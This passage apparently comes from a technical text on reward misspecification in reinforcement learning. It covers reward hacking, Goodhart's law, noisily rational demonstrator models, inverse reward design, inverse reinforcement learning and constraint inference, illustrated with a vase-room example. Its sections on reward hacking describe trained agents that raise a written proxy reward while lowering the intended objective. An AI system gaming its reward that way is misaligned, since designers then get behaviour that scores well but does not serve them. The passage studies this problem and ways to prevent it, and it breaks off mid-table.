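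However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed and commute time are correlated in the same simulator when all the cars drive as people normally do. The two results are not directly comparable, since Pan and colleagues correlated the totals of whole runs and Laidlaw and colleagues looked at individual moments. But they illustrate that the correlation between two rewards depends on the behaviour being measured. Drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so recordings of ordinary traffic would show almost the same correlation whether the designer considered such a stop slightly bad or very bad.

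Training on the written reward shifts behaviour towards states where that reward is high. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this shift. They start from a *base policy*, such as a model of human driving. They call a written reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the intended objective in the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy does worse on the intended objective than the base policy.

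They checked the definition in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, in the tomato grid, and on a language model. In every case, the written reward correlated positively with the intended objective under the base policy, but training on the written reward lowered the score on the intended objective. That score fell from about −2,300 for the base policy to about −57,000 in traffic, from −12.3 to −29.6 in the pandemic simulator, and from 5.9 to 2.4 in the tomato grid.

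*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent reaches a state that the base policy never visits. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward places no limit on how bad that state may be, because the reward was checked only in states the base policy visits.

### When a reward is hackable

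Some rewards might still be safe to optimise without any such check. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for them using a strict standard. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, moving from one policy to the other can raise the written return and lower the intended one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and an improvement in one can never make the other worse.

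Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the written reward gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. If the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, there are eight possible policies. The omission is safe because the written reward and the owner never rank two of these policies in opposite orders. But if the written reward gives a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

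Omitting only the kitchen from the reward is no longer safe once the robot's choices can involve chance. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen is worth 2 points to the owner but earns 1 under the written reward. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom half the time, is worth 1.5 and earns 1.5. The second policy therefore earns more reward, although it is worth less to the owner.

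The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step. If the set of available policies contains an *open set* (roughly, some policy together with every slight variation on it), then any two rewards that are unhackable on the available policies must rank them all identically, unless one of the rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same return. A useful reward is therefore hackable unless it ranks these policies exactly as the intended objective does.

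The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum. Each term is a count of how often the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later steps discounted, multiplied by the reward for that action. If two rewards rank policies differently, their weights point in different directions, so some small change in the counts will raise one sum and lower the other. The agent can make that change when every slight variation of its policy is available.

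The condition is easy to meet, because the set of all stochastic policies contains an open set. The set of policies whose return under the written reward is within any fixed distance of the best possible also contains one, so considering only well-trained agents does not help. The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, for which a designer can always find an unhackable reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the intended one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the result for finite sets by stating an assumption missing from the original proof, that the policies' counts must not all lie on one straight line.

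*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory to faulty simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks the policies exactly as reality does. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies offers less protection than it does for rewards, because every imperfect simulator may still be exploitable.

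Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. One badly ranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever find them. The definition also counts policies that earn little of the written reward but would please the designer greatly. Training on the written reward is unlikely to find such a policy if it is complex, but a simple one could turn up early and lead people to trust a reward that later fails them. Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability too restrictive a standard, because a written reward meets it only if it is a rescaled copy of the intended one, which is unlikely in practice. The theorem does rule out the hope that a reward for a narrow task could be incomplete and still safe under any amount of optimisation.

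### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on a flawed reward will at first improve performance on the intended objective, but that too much training will reduce it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and networks of random transitions, and drew an intended reward at random for each. They blended it with a second random reward in different proportions to make ten written rewards, some close to the intended one and some far from it. For each written reward, they increased optimisation pressure in steps from none, where the agent acts at random, towards the maximum. In 19.3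 per cent of the experiments, performance on the intended objective rose and then fell. Because the rewards were random, the figure does not measure how often rewards written by people fail, but it shows that the effect can occur without rewards designed to produce it.

Their explanation is geometric, and an invented example illustrates it. A robot can work up to 10 hours a day, delivering or tidying. The designer values an hour of delivery at 1 point and an hour of tidying at 2, but the written reward swaps these values. The robot starts with 1 hour of delivery and 3 of tidying, which earns 5 points and is worth 7 to the designer. The quickest way to raise the written score is to add 2 hours of delivery for every hour of tidying. The robot does this until the day is full, with 5 hours of each and both scores at 15. After that, it can earn more only by replacing tidying with delivery. It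 ends with 10 hours of delivery, which earns 20 points but is worth 10 to the designer.

While the robot had spare hours, the written and intended rewards agreed well enough for both to rise. The intended reward began to fall when the robot reached the limit of what was possible and had to move along it. A real problem has many such limits, and the agent changes direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues show that after each turn, the same amount of change in behaviour raises the written reward by less. The more slowly the written reward rises, the more likely the intended reward is to be falling.

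This suggests stopping training early. If a designer can put an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, treated as directions in space, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate a minimum rate of gain. Once gains slow below that rate, further training would lower the score on some intended objective within that angle. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the minimum rate is 1.34 points per unit of change. The robot gains 2.24 points per unit while it has spare hours and 0.71 afterwards, so training stops when the day is full, before the intended score begins to drop.

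The early-stopping rule has to protect every designer whose true objective lies within the chosen angle of the written reward, including some who would have wanted training to continue. For example, a designer who cared only about deliveries would also fall within 37 degrees, but would get 5 hours of deliveries instead of 10. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every decline but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The designer must also estimate how far the written reward might be from an objective that nobody has fully written down. If the true angle is larger than that estimate, the policy can turn out as badly as one trained without stopping.

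## What a demonstration reveals that the reward does not

In the room described earlier, the direct route takes 6 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 8. Taking the detour is evidence that the person wanted to avoid breaking the vase, because someone who didn't mind would have had little reason to take two extra steps. The recording shows only the detour, so to make this inference, a learner has to treat the demonstration as a choice and compare it with what else the person could have done.

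### The noisily rational model

Putting numbers on that evidence requires an assumption about how people choose. If the learner assumes that people always take the best option, a single careless step rules out the true reward completely. The usual assumption is instead that people are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. They mostly choose well, and they make small mistakes more often than large ones. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), this is still the standard model of human choice in learning from feedback. The probability that a person takes trajectory ξ is

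P(ξ | r) = exp(β × r(ξ)) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(ξ′))

where r(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory and the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have taken. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks better options. With β at 0 they choose at random, and with a very large β they almost always choose the best.

In the vase room, with β at 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

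| If breaking the vase costs | Return of direct route | Return of detour | Probability of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 points | −1 | 2 | 0.95 |

A detour is therefore about 8 times as likely if the vase matters as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, seeing one multiplies the odds that the vase matters by 8. If the robot starts with a probability of 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), one detour raises it to 47 per cent (8 to 9) and a second raises it to 88 per cent (64 to 9).

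A robot that maximises its expected return should take the detour once the probability passes 40 per cent, because the direct route is then worth less than 2 points. One demonstration of the detour is just enough to pass that threshold. But a demonstration of walking straight through the vase is stronger evidence in the other direction, dividing the odds by about 19. After two detours and one walk through the vase, the probability is 28 per cent, so the robot would take the direct route and break the vase.

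The detours give little idea of how much more the vase is worth than the 2 points people lose by going around it. If it were worth 50 points instead of 5, the probability of a detour would rise only from 0.95 to almost 1, and it would take many recordings to tell the two values apart. Rooms with longer detours would help, because if people walk through a vase to save 12 steps, it can hardly be worth 50 points to them.

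Demonstrations reveal the most about a preference when the demonstrator has to give something up to respect it. A recording from a room with no vase teaches the robot nothing about vases, because the person's route is equally likely however much vases matter. A vase in an out-of-the-way corner teaches it little more. If the shortest route already misses the vase and the only route through it is two steps longer, seeing someone take the shortest route raises the probability that the vase matters only from 10 to 11 per cent.

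### How far to trust the model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for the formula. Suppose a person settles for options that are good enough, so their reward falls short of the best available by some average amount. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. The formula describes the most random of them, so it assumes nothing else about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

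*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives a second justification, arguing that the formula is the only consistent rule if preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, better options are more likely to be chosen, and the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. That last condition often fails. Suppose a person can go around the vase on its left or its right. Few people would avoid the vase more often just because it has two sides, but the formula now counts two detours instead of one. Seeing a detour then multiplies the odds that the vase matters by 4.6 instead of 8.

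The choice of β also has a large effect. One detour raises the probability that the vase matters from 10 per cent to 12 per cent if β is 0.1, but to 98 per cent if β is 3. Choices alone can't settle the right value, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A β of 1 has a definite meaning in the vase room only because each step subtracts 1 point. Researchers usually give β a single fixed value, which treats a distracted demonstrator and a careful one alike. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β so that less reliable choices count for less, though it applies this to people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, not to demonstrations.

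The model also assumes an unusually well-informed demonstrator. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a person would have to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes in exactly these proportions. The paper also considers demonstrators who are still learning the task. If an observer assumes only that their average performance approaches the best possible, the observer can generally learn only which action they prefer in each state. Working out how bad the other actions are requires some assumption about which mistakes people make.

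### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to many other kinds of behaviour. They call an action a *reward-rational choice* if the formula can describe it as a choice from a set of options. An observer has to specify the *choice set*, meaning everything the person could have done, and a *grounding function*, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because the reward applies to trajectories, and a sentence or a button press is not a trajectory.

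| What the person does | What they chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | All trajectories they could have taken | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot aside | All the pushes they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Gives an instruction | All the instructions they could have given | Any path that obeys it |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | The path so far, followed by standing still |
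| Leaves a room in some state | All the states they could have produced | The histories that end in that state |
| Writes a reward | All the rewards they could have written | The robot's behaviour in training under that reward |

Someone who switches off a robot as it rolls towards a vase has chosen to have it stop short of its goal rather than carry on. The robot can treat this as evidence that the rest of its planned path was worse than doing nothing. Evidence from several sources can be combined by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices, if those choices are independent given the reward.

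That condition fails when a person can choose how to intervene. If they could have pushed the robot aside but switched it off instead, they probably thought no push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues tested this on a small grid containing lava, with simulated people who could either correct the robot or switch it off. A robot that took account of the unused option learned more about the reward, and its advantage grew as the simulated people chose more sensibly between the two. When they chose at random, a robot that assumed they had a good reason for their choice did badly.

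### Getting the alternatives wrong

When someone compares two trajectories, the robot knows which options they chose between. With a demonstration, it has to guess what alternatives the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead it to infer a worse reward.

Suppose a chair blocked the direct route in the vase room. The person had to go round it, so the detour had a probability of 1 whether or not the vase mattered, and the robot should keep its estimate that the vase matters at 10 per cent. A robot that overlooks the chair will wrongly raise that estimate to 47 per cent after one detour and 88 per cent after two, and more recordings from the same room will raise it further.

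A person may also fail to choose the option they would prefer because they didn't notice it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

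Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from such errors in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from their own list of options. The robot then inferred the reward twice, once using the person's actual list and once using a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list, so a negative figure means the error helped. Each row below covers 24 trials.

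| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Error in the robot's list | Mean regret | Robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 | Usually too high |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 | Usually too low |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 | Usually too high |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 | Usually too low |
| No | Both | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

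The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not make the robot's behaviour worse. The high average in the last row comes from a few disasters, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7, about half of the total. In one example, the person could take only two routes, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. All the other routes on the robot's list were shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth. This reversal can happen only when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list.

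Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake in a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, though a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere would have scored higher. The robot assumed that the person had considered that route and rejected it. This single wrong assumption led to a regret of 0.666.

The small figures in the first two rows are equal and opposite, which follows from a result Freedman and colleagues prove. If the person would give the same demonstration from either of two lists, swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. When both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. The errors need not cancel if a designer always errs in the same direction, for example by always assuming that people notice everything.

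Their advice is to give the robot a long list of options, because this makes the disastrous case less likely. But in the blocked room, adding the blocked route to the list pushes the robot towards believing that the vase matters, which helps if it does matter but misleads the robot otherwise. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew their lists at random, so their averages don't show how often real people would cause each kind of error.

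### A room people already live in

Shah and colleagues show that a robot can find evidence of people's past choices in how they left a room, even without a recording. If Alice has crossed a room many times and the vase in her way is still unbroken, she must have been walking round it.

If the robot knows that Alice has crossed the vase room once, the intact vase is as informative as a recording of her detour, because the vase would have broken without the detour. If there is an even chance that she never crossed the room, the intact vase raises the probability that the vase matters only from 10 per cent to 16 per cent.

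The algorithm that Shah and colleagues developed, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, extends this calculation to whole histories. It assumes that Alice acted noisily rationally for T steps before the robot arrived, and that her reward is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. If θ (theta) stands for the weights and s₀ for the state the robot finds, then

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

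where the sum covers every possible history of T steps that ends in s₀. The algorithm looks for weights that make s₀ likely, with a mild preference for small ones. At each step it works out how every possible history would change the weights if it were a recorded demonstration, then averages these changes, counting likelier histories more. The robot plans using the sum of the inferred reward and a multiple of the written one.

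Shah and colleagues compared this with two methods that discourage side effects without inferring what anyone wants. One penalises any change to the features of the starting state. The other, called relative reachability, penalises actions that make other states harder to reach.

| Task | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
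| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Reach a door without breaking a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Harvest apples, with no written reward | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train running, when the written reward includes it | Succeeded | Partly | Partly | Succeeded |
| Keep the train running, when the written reward omits it | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
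| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The penalty for change led the robot to break the moving train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. Keeping the train running meant using a battery, which both penalties discouraged. One battery was missing and the train still worked, so the algorithm that simulated the past inferred that Alice was willing to use batteries to keep the train running. In the apple task, two apples were already in her basket, so it inferred that she wanted apples.

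The vase in the last task was nowhere near Alice's shortest path, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it. When Shah and colleagues withheld her starting position, the robot avoided the vase. The algorithm then had to consider that she might have started by the purple door, where the shortest path to her goal would have broken the vase. Uncertainty about the past helped here because it added possible histories in which Alice could have broken something.

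The assumed length of that history, T, also matters. If T is too short, almost any goal could explain what Alice did. If T is too long, the algorithm still learns what to avoid, because a vase that survives longer is better evidence that she avoided breaking it. But it becomes worse at learning tasks, because two apples collected in 100 steps suggest that she hardly cared about apples.

These were small grids with features chosen by hand, and the algorithm had an exact model of how each world worked. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method to simulated robots with too many possible histories to list. They trained neural networks to work backwards from the observed state, predicting the previous action and then the state before it. The algorithm compares these simulated pasts with what a person would do under its current estimate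 of the reward, and adjusts the estimate until the two agree. In some cases it reproduced a skill from a single state, such as a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg. However, that state came from a policy trained to perform the skill and included the speeds of the joints, so it was much clearer evidence of the intended behavior than the state of an ordinary living room would be.

Lindner and colleagues note that Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, in which case the mess doesn't show how tidy he would like it to be. People also value some things that no one worked to produce. For example, people need the oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so Shah and colleagues' algorithm would not infer that people want to keep it.

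### The written reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as one more piece of evidence about what its designer wants. It assumes that a designer is likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, but the reward may be a poor guide in other situations.

Suppose the designer of the vase robot pictured only an empty room. Rewards with and without a penalty for breaking vases would produce the same behaviour there, so the missing penalty is no evidence that the designer doesn't care about vases, and the probability that they do stays at 10 per cent. If the designer had pictured a room with a vase on the direct route, the omission would be strong evidence that they don't care, because a designer who did would have accepted a return of −1 when 2 was available. With β at 1 and only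 these two rewards to choose from, the probability that they care would fall to 0.6 per cent.

In general, let w̃ be the weights in the written reward and w* the weights in the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[ w* · φ(ξ) ])

where M is the training environment, φ(ξ) counts the features along a trajectory ξ, and the average E covers the trajectories the robot would follow in M if it used w̃. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. The exact calculation is usually impractical, because it requires planning with every reward the designer might have written. One of their approximations runs the robot on the written reward in the training environment, treats the result as β demonstrations, and applies inverse reinforcement learning. The more skilled the designer is assumed to be, the more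 demonstrations the reward counts for.

A robot that knows its reward is uncertain may still break the vase if it maximises expected return. With a 10 per cent chance that breaking the vase is penalised by 5 points, the direct route has an expected return of 3.5, compared with 2 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. In that case the direct route returns −1 and the detour still returns 2, so the robot takes the detour.

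They tested this approach in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer considered only dirt, grass and target squares, and trained the robot on a map that was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map was 5 per cent lava. In the simpler tests, where the robot had an indicator for each terrain, it entered the lava less often with this approach than when it followed the written reward literally. The approach also helped when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about lava, one reporting grass and the other a target. The robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

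In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava and saw each square only as 50 noisy numbers. The designer's reward came from a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, so its score for lava was arbitrary. The robot still avoided the lava, because many rewards that fitted the training map equally well would have penalised it. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, since it sometimes mistook lava for a target.

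The designers in these experiments were simulated, and the method can work only if the candidates it considers include something close to the intended reward. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. A demonstration in the new terrain could also show the robot which unfamiliar things to avoid and which to seek, since a person would walk round the lava and stop for the gold.

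## Inferring the missing reward or constraint from demonstrations

The vase calculations have compared only a few candidate rewards at a time. A designer rarely has such a short list, so inverse reinforcement learning searches a space of rewards. It usually treats each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps taken or vases broken. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm finds the weights.

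### Matching the demonstrator's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this search into a loop:

1. Average the features over the demonstrations. These averages are the demonstrator's *feature counts*.
2. Pick any policy and work out its feature counts.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy tried so far by the widest margin. Stop if even that margin is tiny.
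4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, work out its feature counts and return to step 3.

Suppose the features in the vase room are steps taken and vases broken, and the robot can take up to 20 steps to reach the goal. The demonstrator always takes the detour, so the target is 8 steps and 0 vases. The robot starts with the direct route, which takes 6 steps and breaks 1 vase. In the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two versions, the first weights are the target minus the direct route's counts, which gives +2 for each step and −1 for each vase. This reward favours long routes, so its best policy wanders for 20 steps. The second set of weights must score the demonstrator's route above both the wandering and the direct route. It penalises each step, and penalises a broken vase 14 times as heavily. The detour now scores highest and its counts match the target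 exactly, so the algorithm stops.

The designer would have put the vase at 5 steps, so the algorithm has found the right policy with the wrong reward. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only the policy. A policy's return is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by its weight, so two policies with the same counts have the same return whatever the weights are. More generally, if μ(π) and μ_E are the feature counts of the learner and the demonstrator, and w* holds the true weights, then

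| w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E | ≤ ‖ μ(π) − μ_E ‖

provided the sizes of the true weights add up to no more than 1. A learner that gets within a small distance of the demonstrator's counts therefore gets within that distance of the demonstrator's return, without knowing w*.

Abbeel and Ng also prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and they calculate how many demonstrations are enough. Their estimate is very conservative, at about 19,000 demonstrations for 95 per cent confidence with 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return.

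In their driving experiment, two minutes of demonstration were enough for the algorithm to imitate each of five driving styles. One of the two researchers gave the demonstrations, and some of the styles were deliberately dangerous. The learner's car drove faster than every other car on a simulated highway and could only choose a lane or leave the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and a person then picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

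| Driving style | Time in collision: demonstrator, learner | Time in right lane: demonstrator, learner | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0%, 0.01% | 59.8%, 60.4% | −0.08 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7%, 13.3% | 47.0%, 57.6% | +0.23 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0%, 0% | 70.6%, 74.5% | −0.11 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0%, 5.7% | 29.1%, 26.7% | +0.11 |
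| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0%, 5.4% | 0%, 0% | +0.01 |

The last two drivers spent the same share of the time in collision, but one was aiming at cars and the other was ignoring them. The inferred weights reflect this difference, with a clear reward for collisions in the first case and almost none in the second. However, Abbeel and Ng guarantee nothing about the weights. They also had no true reward to score the policies against, so they could judge them only by their counts and by how the driving looked. The table also shows that the method infers a preference for safety only if the demonstrator has one.

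### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of policies can share the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's loop has no principle for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the probability distribution over routes with the highest *entropy*, meaning the most evenly spread one that still matches the demonstrator's counts. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the demonstrations. When the environment is deterministic, the result is the noisily rational formula again, but the probability of route ζ, P(ζ | θ), now depends on the reward θ · f(ζ). Here f(ζ) counts the features along the route, and θ holds the weights, which absorb β.

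The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction of each adjustment, is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ)

where f̃ is the demonstrator's average count and the sum is the count that the current weights predict. If people break fewer vases than predicted, the weight on broken vases goes down. The weights stop moving when the two counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

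Suppose people take the detour on 19 walks out of 20, so they break an average of 0.05 vases per walk. Suppose also that only the two original routes are possible and the weight on each step stays at −1. With a weight of 0 on vases, the formula predicts 0.88 broken vases per walk. The gradient is 0.05 − 0.88 = −0.83, so the weight falls. It settles at −4.9, close to the designer's figure.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, too many to list every route. The algorithm instead works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often each road is used. The 22 features described turns and the roads' types, speeds and numbers of lanes. The test set contained 7,403 held-out trips.

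| Method | Share of the driver's route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Best rival method for inferring rewards | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Inferring the drivers' preferences by any method gave most of the improvement over the fastest route, and using maximum entropy added a little more.

### Leaving the vase off the list

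Both methods can give weight only to features that someone has listed. In the first example, suppose the designer forgets "vases broken" and lists only the number of steps. The target is now 8 steps. The direct route takes 6, so the first weight is again positive and the robot again wanders for 20 steps. This time the algorithm stops there, because it can meet the target by mixing the two policies. Taking the direct route on six walks out of seven and wandering on the other averages exactly 8 steps.

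The feature counts match exactly, yet the robot breaks the vase on at least six walks out of seven. Its average intended return is −2.3 at best. A robot that followed the written reward without seeing any demonstrations would have got −1.

Maximum entropy has the same problem. If people take the detour on 19 walks out of 20, the best-fitting reward gives them about 1.5 points for each step, as though they liked long walks. If they take it half the time, the reward per step is zero and the detours look random.

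Abbeel and Ng's theory allows for features missing from the designer's list. They show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest gap, in any one state, between the true reward and the reward the listed features can express. This gap is small if the designer forgot a slight preference for the middle lane, but large if the designer forgot a vase worth 5 points in a task worth 10. They also point out that a separate feature for every state and action could express any reward. However, weights learned this way in one room would not help the robot with a vase in the next.

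### Keeping the written reward and inferring the constraint

The methods above ignore the written reward, although its designer probably got part of it right. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) keeps the written reward for the task, which is often easy to specify, and uses demonstrations to infer what the agent must avoid.

They build on Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who start by working out what a noisily rational person would do under the written reward alone. They then consider possible *constraints*, each of which forbids a state, an action or anything with a particular feature. With a set of constraints C, the probability of N demonstrations is

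P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) ÷ Z(C)^N

where R is the written reward, the product covers the demonstrated routes ξ, and Z(C) adds up exp(R) over every route that C still allows. If C forbids any of the demonstrated routes, the probability is zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most expected behaviour without ruling out anything the demonstrators did. The algorithm adds constraints one at a time on this basis.

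In the vase room, under the written reward, the direct route has a probability of 0.88 and the detour 0.12, so three detours in a row have a probability of about 0.002. Forbidding the vase's square removes the direct route and raises that probability to 1, while forbidding a corner that neither route crosses leaves it at about 0.002.

This approach partly solves the problem of the forgotten feature. The robot needs no concept of a vase, because the square the vase stands on is itself a candidate constraint. Anwar and colleagues give the example of two bridges, the shorter of which has a lion on it in the real world but not in the simulator. When an expert takes the longer bridge despite earning less of the written reward, the learner can infer that something is wrong with the shorter one without knowing about the lion. But a ban on a square doesn't help in another room where the vase stands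 elsewhere. A ban on breaking vases would carry over, but it requires a feature for vases, and the recordings from the first room fit both bans equally well.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people. For the recordings, they first learned an ordinary reward from people walking through an empty space, then used later walks to detect a new obstacle. Their algorithm checks states and actions individually, which is impractical when there are too many to list. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network to judge whether each action in each state is allowed. They alternate between training a policy under the current constraints and updating the network to forbid what the policy does but the expert does not. They report that the learned constraints also work for agents with different bodies or different rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on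 Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists maximum entropy methods among the most studied for inferring constraints in deterministic environments.

Under this formula, banning something nobody demonstrated either raises the probability of the demonstrations or leaves it unchanged, so the best-fitting answer would forbid everything except what the demonstrators did. Researchers therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, and Anwar and colleagues add a term that discourages the network from forbidding things.

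Researchers also generally assume that the written reward is correct apart from the missing constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that without this assumption, many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same demonstrations. With it, the learner will forbid the vase's square even if people take the detour because they like looking out of a window along the way.

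Constraints of this kind are also absolute. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn one only if every demonstration respects it, so a single demonstration in which someone walks into the vase prevents it from learning the ban. Once the robot has learned a ban, it will take a detour of any length to obey it, and if the vase stands in the only doorway, it cannot reach the goal. An absolute ban is reasonable for hitting pedestrians but less reasonable for breaking a vase worth 5 points.

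### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Maximum entropy found a weight of −4.9 for the vase with the penalty for a step already fixed at 1. If the learner has to infer both penalties, the recordings determine only that the vase penalty minus twice the step penalty must be about 2.9. Each reward below predicts a detour on 95 per cent of walks in the original room, but the best route elsewhere depends on which reward is used.

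| Cost of a step | Cost of the vase | Best route if the detour adds 4 steps | Best route if the detour adds 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (people enjoy walking) | 0 | Detour | Detour |
| 0 | 2.9 | Detour | Detour |
| 1 | 4.9 | Detour | Direct |
| 3 | 8.9 | Direct | Direct |

Recordings from a second room, where the detour is longer, would provide a second equation and determine both costs, if the model of how people choose is right. More recordings from the first room cannot determine both.

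Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show when this ambiguity matters. If the demonstrator is noisily rational and the learner has unlimited data, the ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the demonstrations were given, because the inferred reward ranks all policies there exactly as the true reward does. They also show that this guarantee does not extend to an environment where the agent's actions have different effects.

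### Wrong models of the demonstrator

People are not exactly noisily rational, so a learner might try to infer both what they want and how they choose from the same recordings. Someone who takes the detour may value the vase and choose well, but someone who wanted the vase broken and reliably chose the worst option would take the detour too. The second explanation is absurd, though it is hardly more complicated than the first. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single set of data. The learner also needs some assumption about people that comes from outside the data.

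Since any such assumption will be somewhat wrong, the practical question is which errors do little harm. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper answers this for unlimited data:

| Error in the learner's assumptions | What remains true of the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong β for a noisily rational person | It ranks every policy correctly |
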